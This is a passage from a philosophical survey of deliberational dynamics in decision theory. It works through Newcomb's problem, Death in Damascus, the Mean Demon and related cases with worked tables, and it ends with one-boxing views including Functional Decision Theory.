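|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 666,667 | 334,333 |
| t = 997, shifting towards two boxes | 998/999 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
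| t = 997, shifting towards one box | 1/999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 999,000 | 999,000 |

After t = 997 the evidential rule favours taking both boxes, whichever way the agent's opinion has shifted. Jeffrey measured t in thousandths of a minute, so she comes to prefer two boxes after about a minute's thought. As t grows without limit, V and U converge, and the two theories agree.

But the same urn gives a different result if p, her probability of taking both boxes, follows Skyrms's law of motion. At p = 1/2, taking one box is better by about $332,000, so p falls and her beliefs about the urn move along the mirror-image path, where D = p/(1 + p). When p reaches 1/999, D is 0.001 and the acts tie. She stops there, almost sure of taking one box, as in Skyrms's own model.

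Jeffrey's agent gets past this point because in his model her beliefs change with time, whereas in Skyrms's they change in response to expected value. The density keeps narrowing whatever V is. Oddly, she prefers both boxes after t = 997 on the mirror-image path, but grows ever surer that she will take only one. The urn shows that V and U can converge if opinion moves far enough, but it gives no reason to expect that an agent guided by V would let it move that far.

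Jeffrey saw that the model depends on a fallible predictor. If the draws are certain to match, the urn must contain only one kind of ticket. D then stays at 1, and the evidential rule favours taking one box right up to the moment of decision. He set this case aside as "very hard to swallow as a real possibility".

### How far the agreement extends

Skyrms cited the 1988 paper for a special case in which V and U agree in the limit. He had used his nice demon example to show that this agreement does not hold for every set of starting beliefs, because V stays at 1 for going left and 2 for going right however the agent deliberates.

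V and U can assign different values to an act and still recommend the same choice. If she ends up certain that she will go right, U is 0 for left and 2 for right. V and U then differ over the value of going left, but both recommend going right. If she ends up certain that she will go left, the two rules recommend different acts.

Which of these happens depends on the rule she follows. An evidential deliberator moves towards going right from any state of real indecision, because going right always has the higher V. A causal deliberator who starts 90 per cent sure she will go left calculates U as 0.9 for left and 0.2 for right, so she moves towards going left. Each ends up with an act that is best by her own rule, and both acts are ratifiable. An evidentialist could therefore say that by the time she acts, her choice is also rational according to causal decision theory. But this is weaker agreement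 than Eells promised, because two agents with the same starting beliefs and desires still do different things.

Skyrms left defenders of evidential theory the option of ruling out such starting beliefs. They would need a reason to do so other than the trouble these beliefs cause for the theory. The beliefs are coherent, and they resemble those of someone who expects a close friend to guess correctly where the two will meet.

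### Is Newcomb's problem a decision problem?

In *Probability Kinematics and Causality*, Jeffrey (1993) credited Skyrms's book with answering questions that had puzzled him for thirty years. He used its dynamic approach to ask how a person's probabilities show that she regards one thing as promoting another. A correlation at a single moment cannot show this, because correlation is symmetric. In *Decision*, Jeffrey answers that one must look at which conditional probabilities she holds constant as her opinions change. She treats an act as a cause of a state if the probability of the state given the act, and its probability given the act's absence, both stay fixed while the probability of the act varies. He calls this constancy rigidity.

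In an ordinary decision, the probabilities of the states given the acts are rigid, so V does not change during deliberation and is all the agent needs. In Newcomb's problem, the acts and the states both depend on a deep state, such as the mix in the urn. The probabilities of each act and each state given the deep state stay fixed, but P(M | A1) and P(M | A2) change. When he wrote the 1988 and 1993 papers, Jeffrey still counted this as a decision problem with an unusual structure. He later held that it is not a genuine decision problem, in *Decision* and, according to Joyce, in *Subjective Probability* (2004).

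One of his arguments is that the usual description of Newcomb's problem contains too much information. Suppose that the predictor leaves the million for 90 per cent of one-boxers and 10 per cent of two-boxers, and that 90 per cent of the people for whom he leaves it take one box. These figures fix the odds of the acts:

P(A1)/P(A2) = [P(A1 | M) × P(M | A2)] / [P(A2 | M) × P(M | A1)] = (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 1

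The agent's choice probability is therefore fixed at 1/2, and she cannot make up her mind without giving up one of the stated probabilities. This is correct, but it counts only against versions of the problem that fix the probabilities both of M given each act and of each act given M. Calculating V requires only P(M | A1) and P(M | A2), and a description of the problem can leave the others open.

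His main argument uses an example from real science. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested in the 1950s that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer, so that smoking would be a sign of cancer and not a cause. Jeffrey imagines a smoker who believes this. She thinks that people with the bad form of the gene have a 0.9 chance of continuing to smoke and a 0.2 chance of cancer, while those with the good form have chances of 0.5 and 0.01. She gives herself a 0.3 chance of having the bad form. Then:

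P(cancer | continue) = (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01)/0.62 ≈ 0.093

P(cancer | quit) = (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01)/0.38 = 0.025

Suppose staying healthy is worth 100 to her if she smokes and 95 if she quits, and cancer is worth 1 if she smokes and 0 if she quits. These values reproduce Jeffrey's results. V is about 1.8 higher for quitting. But continuing would be better by 4.2 if she knew she had the bad form, and by 4.96 if she knew she had the good form.

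This follows the familiar pattern of a metatickle, but Jeffrey draws a different conclusion from it. If she learned which form she had, her probability of continuing would become 0.9 or 0.5. Neither figure is close to 0 or 1, so on her own view she is already committed to a kind of gamble between continuing and quitting, whose outcome she can't choose. She is finding out how her mind is already made up, more than deciding. Jeffrey extends the diagnosis to the prisoner's dilemma. In 1983 he was sure that Alma should confess, but now he says that her trouble is ignorance of what is moving her, not indecision about which act to choose. He compares Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs back to its starting point, in which every step makes sense but the whole does not.

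The argument works for the smoker only if she thinks her chance of continuing is 0.9 or 0.5 however she deliberates. Fisher's hypothesis doesn't commit her to that. A figure of 0.9 for carriers of the bad form could be an average over people who thought hard about quitting and people who never considered it, and she may reasonably think her own chances depend on what she decides. Jeffrey also says that she "would be foolish to quit, or to try to quit", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that she has no decision to make.

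Newcomb's original problem fits the argument even less well. Jeffrey grants that the agent can surely take one box or both, as she chooses, so nothing commits her to a gamble. To apply his diagnosis, he has to suppose that the deep state almost determines her act. But a reliable forecast of what someone will choose does not show that she could not choose otherwise.

Jeffrey's conclusion depends on the requirement that the probabilities of outcomes given acts stay constant during deliberation. Joyce rejects this requirement and still regards Newcomb problems as counterexamples to evidential theory. Maximizing V does lead to acceptable choices in every problem that meets the requirement, but only because the requirement excludes cases in which an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. If a smoker believed Fisher and asked whether to quit, Jeffrey's theory would imply only that she had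 no decision to make, whereas causal decision theory would imply that quitting could not protect her from cancer.

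## Later repairs and uses of deliberational dynamics

Skyrms's evidentialist gets stuck because her evidential gap D depends only on p, her probability of taking both boxes. When the two acts tie, p stops changing, so D stops shrinking. In Huttegger's model, D can shrink even while p stays fixed, because the agent goes on learning about her own attitudes when the acts tie. D keeps shrinking until her act gives her no evidence about the million.

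### Huttegger's model

Huttegger keeps the law of motion and adds a separate rule, which he calls the independence dynamics, for the conditional probabilities P(M | A1) and P(M | A2). When they differ, the higher one falls and the lower one rises. Once they are equal they stay equal, so a correlation that introspection has removed does not come back.

Skyrms assumed that D vanishes only as the agent becomes certain of her act. Huttegger thinks this assumption is too narrow, because an agent could have learned everything there is to learn about her attitudes and still be undecided.

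In the simplest version of the model, P(M | A1) and P(M | A2) always add up to one, so D is 1 − 2P(M | A2). The acts tie when P(M | A2) is 0.4995. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent starts from the usual 9/10 and 1/10, D halves after every round, and p follows the Darwin rule.

| Rounds completed | P(M given A2) | D | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
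| 10 | 0.4996 | 0.0008 | 0.02 |
| about 1,900 | 0.5 | almost 0 | 0.5 |
| about 4,200 | 0.5 | almost 0 | 0.99 |

She leans increasingly towards taking one box for ten rounds, reverses after P(M | A2) passes 0.4995, and ends up certain that she will take both. The reversal is slow because only the $1,000 in the transparent box drives it, so if she had to act in the first few hundred rounds she would very probably take one box. Different speeds would change the timing but not the final outcome.

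Oddly, a committed two-boxer ends with even odds on the million. Huttegger attributes this to the simplifying assumption that the two probabilities sum to one. When he lets them vary separately, deliberation still leads to two-boxing, and one can add that the agent grows sure the opaque box is empty whichever act she performs. He also argues that Skyrms's equilibrium is fragile. It survives small disturbances in p, but if introspection brings the two conditional probabilities even slightly closer together at that point, taking both boxes becomes the better act and deliberation leaves the equilibrium.

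Huttegger says that the repair works only if the agent believes that her choice comes only from her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts, which he calls acting with integrity. Someone who thinks that the predictor knows more about how she chooses than she could find out by introspection does not meet this condition, and her D may level off above zero. D does not have to reach zero for her to take both boxes, but it must drop below 0.001. If it levelled off at 0.01, one-boxing would still be better by $9,000.

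Huttegger had objected that Eells's appeal to urgency brings in something that the agent's preferences don't express. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Huttegger's own model, even though the speed of the agent's introspection isn't part of her preferences either. Urgency pushes p towards 0 or 1 without changing V. Introspection changes the agent's probabilities, which evidential decision theory has always taken as given, and she then calculates V from them and follows it as before.

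The charge has more force against the assumption that she keeps introspecting. Huttegger holds that an ideal agent bases her choice on all the information available to her. The evidential rule does not require this, and in Newcomb's problem it seems to advise against it. By her starting probabilities, taking one box at once is worth 900,000, while deliberating until she takes both is worth 101,000. If she evaluated further deliberation by its V, she would stop. So the requirement to keep deliberating has to come from outside evidential decision theory. Huttegger also acknowledges that when introspection is incomplete, the outcome can depend on how fast it works relative to the law of motion, which brings his model closer to Eells's.

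### Death in Damascus

Newcomb's problem is an easy case for the repair, because once D is zero, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the probability of M. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) applied the model to a problem that Gibbard and Harper introduced to decision theory, in which neither act is better in every state. Death tells Tereza, who is in Damascus, that he is coming for her tomorrow. He will go to the city written in his appointment book, which is based on a reliable prediction of where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a small cost.

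| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and f the probability that he is in Aleppo given that she flees. Then V is 10s for staying and 9 − 10f for fleeing, so the acts tie when s + f = 0.9. The evidential rule favours staying if the sum is higher and fleeing if it is lower.

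Khan assumes that introspection moves s and f towards each other at the same rate, since Tereza has no reason to trust one more than the other. Their sum then never changes, so deliberation can't move her past the tie, and her starting probabilities determine what she does. If Death is equally good at predicting stayers and fleers, the sum is 1 and she becomes certain that she will stay. If s is 0.01 and f is 0.8, the sum is 0.81 and she becomes certain that she will flee.

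In Newcomb's problem the tie depends on the difference D between the two conditional probabilities, and introspection shrinks D, so the agent has to pass through the tie. Khan proves that the contrast holds for all payoffs of these two forms. In Death in Damascus, let a be the value of survival, b the value of death and c the value lost by fleeing. The tie then lies where s + f = (a − b − c)/(a − b). In problems like Newcomb's, let a and b be the values of a full and an empty opaque box and c the sure extra. The tie then lies where D = c/(a − b).

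A causal deliberator instead ends up undecided. She values the two acts equally when Death has a 0.45 chance of being in Aleppo. If his predictions are 99 per cent reliable, that happens when her probability of fleeing is about 0.449, and deliberation leaves her there. The evidentialist would reach the same state only if introspection took a less direct route and the two processes ran at exactly the right relative speeds. Khan considers such an agreement forced.

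Khan's result depends on keeping the sum of s and f fixed. At the end of the process Tereza may be certain that she will stay and still give Death an even chance of being in Aleppo, although she began by thinking him an excellent predictor. Huttegger removed the same oddity from his own model by letting the committed two-boxer grow sure that the opaque box is empty. If leaning towards staying likewise made Tereza surer that Death would be in Damascus whatever she did, fleeing would start to look better, and this would draw her back towards the causal deliberator's indecision without any fine tuning of speeds. That version would need its own defence, but it suggests that Khan has refuted one form of the repair but not every form.

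### Causal decision theory without a stable choice

Causal decision theorists have their own use for deliberational dynamics, because in cases like Tereza's their advice changes as the agent becomes more inclined towards one act or the other. Skyrms gives a clear example, the Mean Demon, who predicts which of two acts the agent will perform and arranges a loss for her if she performs it.

| | Demon predicted act 1 | Demon predicted act 2 |
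|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | −50 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | −100 |

The agent is sure that the demon predicts correctly. V is therefore −50 for act 1 and −100 for act 2, so an evidentialist performs act 1. For a causal decision theorist, neither act is ratifiable, because if she supposes that she will do either one, she expects to lose nothing by doing the other.

Let x be her probability of performing act 1. Then U is −50x for act 1 and −100(1 − x) for act 2. At x = 0.5 these are −25 and −50, so x rises. At x = 0.9 they are −45 and −10, so x falls. They are equal at x = 2/3, where both are about −33, and any deliberation that follows the law of motion smoothly will settle there. The agent has then learned everything she can from her own inclinations, and she still has no reason to prefer one act to the other.

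What the agent should do next became a pressing question in 2007, when Andy Egan presented problems of this type as counterexamples to causal decision theory. In one of them, Murder Lesion, the agent could improve life in her country by shooting a despot, but a brain lesion makes people more willing to shoot and sure to miss. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) sets the value of a hit at 10, a miss at −30 and not shooting at 0. The agent initially gives herself a 20 per cent chance of having the lesion, so U is 2 for shooting, and causal decision theory seems to recommend it. Egan found shooting plainly irrational, because most people who shoot have the lesion.

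Joyce answers that the agent is not yet in a position to decide. That she favours shooting is evidence that she has the lesion, and acting without using this evidence would be like asking for another card in blackjack without looking at the one she holds. So he requires her to take in all the free information about what her acts would cause. Once she has, her probability of having the lesion is 25 per cent and U is 0 for both acts. Joyce concludes that she may either shoot or not. She will regret whichever she chooses, but when she chooses, she thinks there is only a 25 per cent chance that the facts would warrant regret about shooting, and her utilities at that time already take account of this.

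Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, also has the agent decide from equilibrium, but he does so because he takes regret more seriously. In his view, no rational agent makes a decision she can foresee regretting. He identifies a "mixed decision" with the probabilities the agent gives her acts at the end of deliberation. Faced with the Mean Demon, she decides rationally if she ends up giving act 1 a probability of 2/3. On this view, decision theory evaluates her beliefs about what she will do rather than the acts themselves, which Arntzenius admits is "odd, to say the least". Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases Arntzenius's proposal relies on a mistaken calculation of expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's proposal.

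Both accounts require the agent to reach equilibrium. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, drops that requirement. He argues that causal decision theory evaluates an agent's acts at every moment by her beliefs at that moment, and that if she stops deliberating early, she should perform the act that looks best then. If her time runs out when she is 90 per cent sure that she will perform act 1, she should perform act 2. Armendt thinks Egan's mistake was to treat the theory's initial recommendation as still applying after the agent's beliefs have changed.

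Armendt seems right that a general theory has to cover interrupted deliberation, since thinking takes time and Joyce's requirement applies only to information that takes no time or other resources to get. Joyce could agree with him about an agent who has to hurry. Their views differ little in practice. An agent who recognises early that deliberation will end in a tie can just pick, and Armendt thinks all three accounts can endorse this shortcut.

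### Does calculating a utility give evidence about one's act?

All these uses of the method assume that when an agent finds one act better than another, she should become somewhat more confident that she will do the better one. Wolfgang Schwarz likes the resulting picture but asks why this response is rational and how large the change should be. In *Back to ratificationism?* (2014) he adds that Jeffrey conditioning, the obvious way to calculate the change, gives implausible results in some problems.

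Joyce answers the first question. An agent who believes that she is free to do what she wants, and that she will do what she judges best, learns something about her future act when she learns which act she judges best. This explains the direction of the change but not its size. As Joyce recognises, it also applies only to agents who have to work out their utilities, because an agent who saw all the consequences of her beliefs at once would already be in equilibrium. Arntzenius goes further and calls the dynamic model a "crutch" for showing that an equilibrium exists.

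For the Mean Demon that attitude does little harm, since there is only one equilibrium. Where there are several, the course of deliberation can affect which one the agent reaches. In Schwarz's example, an agent may open a white box, open a black box, or leave both shut and receive one cent. If the predictor foresaw that she would open the black box, the white box holds a million dollars and the black box two dollars. If the predictor foresaw white, the black box holds a thousand dollars and the white box one dollar. If the predictor foresaw that she would open neither, both are empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable act, although an agent who opens a box can expect at least a dollar. Deliberation usually leads to indecision between the two boxes, which is much better than opening neither, but an agent who starts out more than 99.999 per cent sure of opening neither can end up doing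 so and receive only the cent.

Schwarz concedes that nobody would plausibly start there. His general worry is more damaging to Skyrms's argument against Eells, which depends entirely on the evidentialist's starting point. If the law of motion has no good justification, that argument no longer explains why she ends up in one place rather than the other.

He also considers doing without the path. If an agent can choose to be undecided, then a suitable state of indecision is ratifiable, and she can go straight to the best ratifiable option. He finds this attractive but is not fully convinced, because a decision problem could include a penalty for indecision.

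### Those who would take one box

Everyone discussed so far who wanted to reconcile the two theories assumed that taking both boxes is right. Many evidentialists disagree. Khan names Arif Ahmed (*Evidence, Decision and Causality*, 2014), Terence Horgan and Paul Horwich as philosophers who accept the evidential answer, which is to take one box. For them, Skyrms's finding that an evidentialist ends up almost sure of taking one box is not a problem, and a repair that leads her to take both makes her decision worse.

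The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. With the usual probabilities, they receive $900,000 on average, while two-boxers receive $101,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the two groups did not have the same opportunities. Most two-boxers found the opaque box empty and would have had $1,000 less if they had taken only that box.

Arntzenius, who rejects the argument from wealth, adds his own objection. Suppose a friend with the same beliefs and desires as the agent has looked inside the boxes and may tell her only what to do. Whatever the friend saw, he would advise her to take both boxes, and the agent knows this in advance. Arntzenius thinks it is irrational for her to prefer an act that she knows her better-informed self would reject. A one-boxer can answer that people who would follow such advice mostly find nothing in the opaque box, but this repeats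 the argument from wealth and will not persuade anyone who has already rejected it.

An evidentialist who takes one box also has to resist the metatickle defence, because if introspection reduced D to zero, she would have to take both boxes by her own rule. Her best reply is to appeal to the predictor's record. Suppose the record covers people who examined their motives carefully, and nine in ten of the one-boxers among them still found the million. She then has good evidence that introspection misses something the predictor can detect. Huttegger treats such an agent as a special case, but an agent told only that the predictor is very reliable, even with reflective people, seems to be in the same position.

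Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes mainly on artificial intelligence, takes one box in Newcomb's problem but is not an evidentialist. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), he and Nate Soares treat a choice as the output of a decision procedure, which the predictor has modelled to make the forecast. The agent should choose the output that would have the best results everywhere the procedure is used, including in the predictor's model, so she should take one box. But if a gene causes both smoking and cancer, who has the gene does not depend on anyone's decision procedure, so an agent who enjoys smoking may smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore agree with Eells about the medical cases without needing a metatickle. They disagree with him about Newcomb's problem however well the agent knows her own mind, because the forecast still depends on the procedure by which she chooses.
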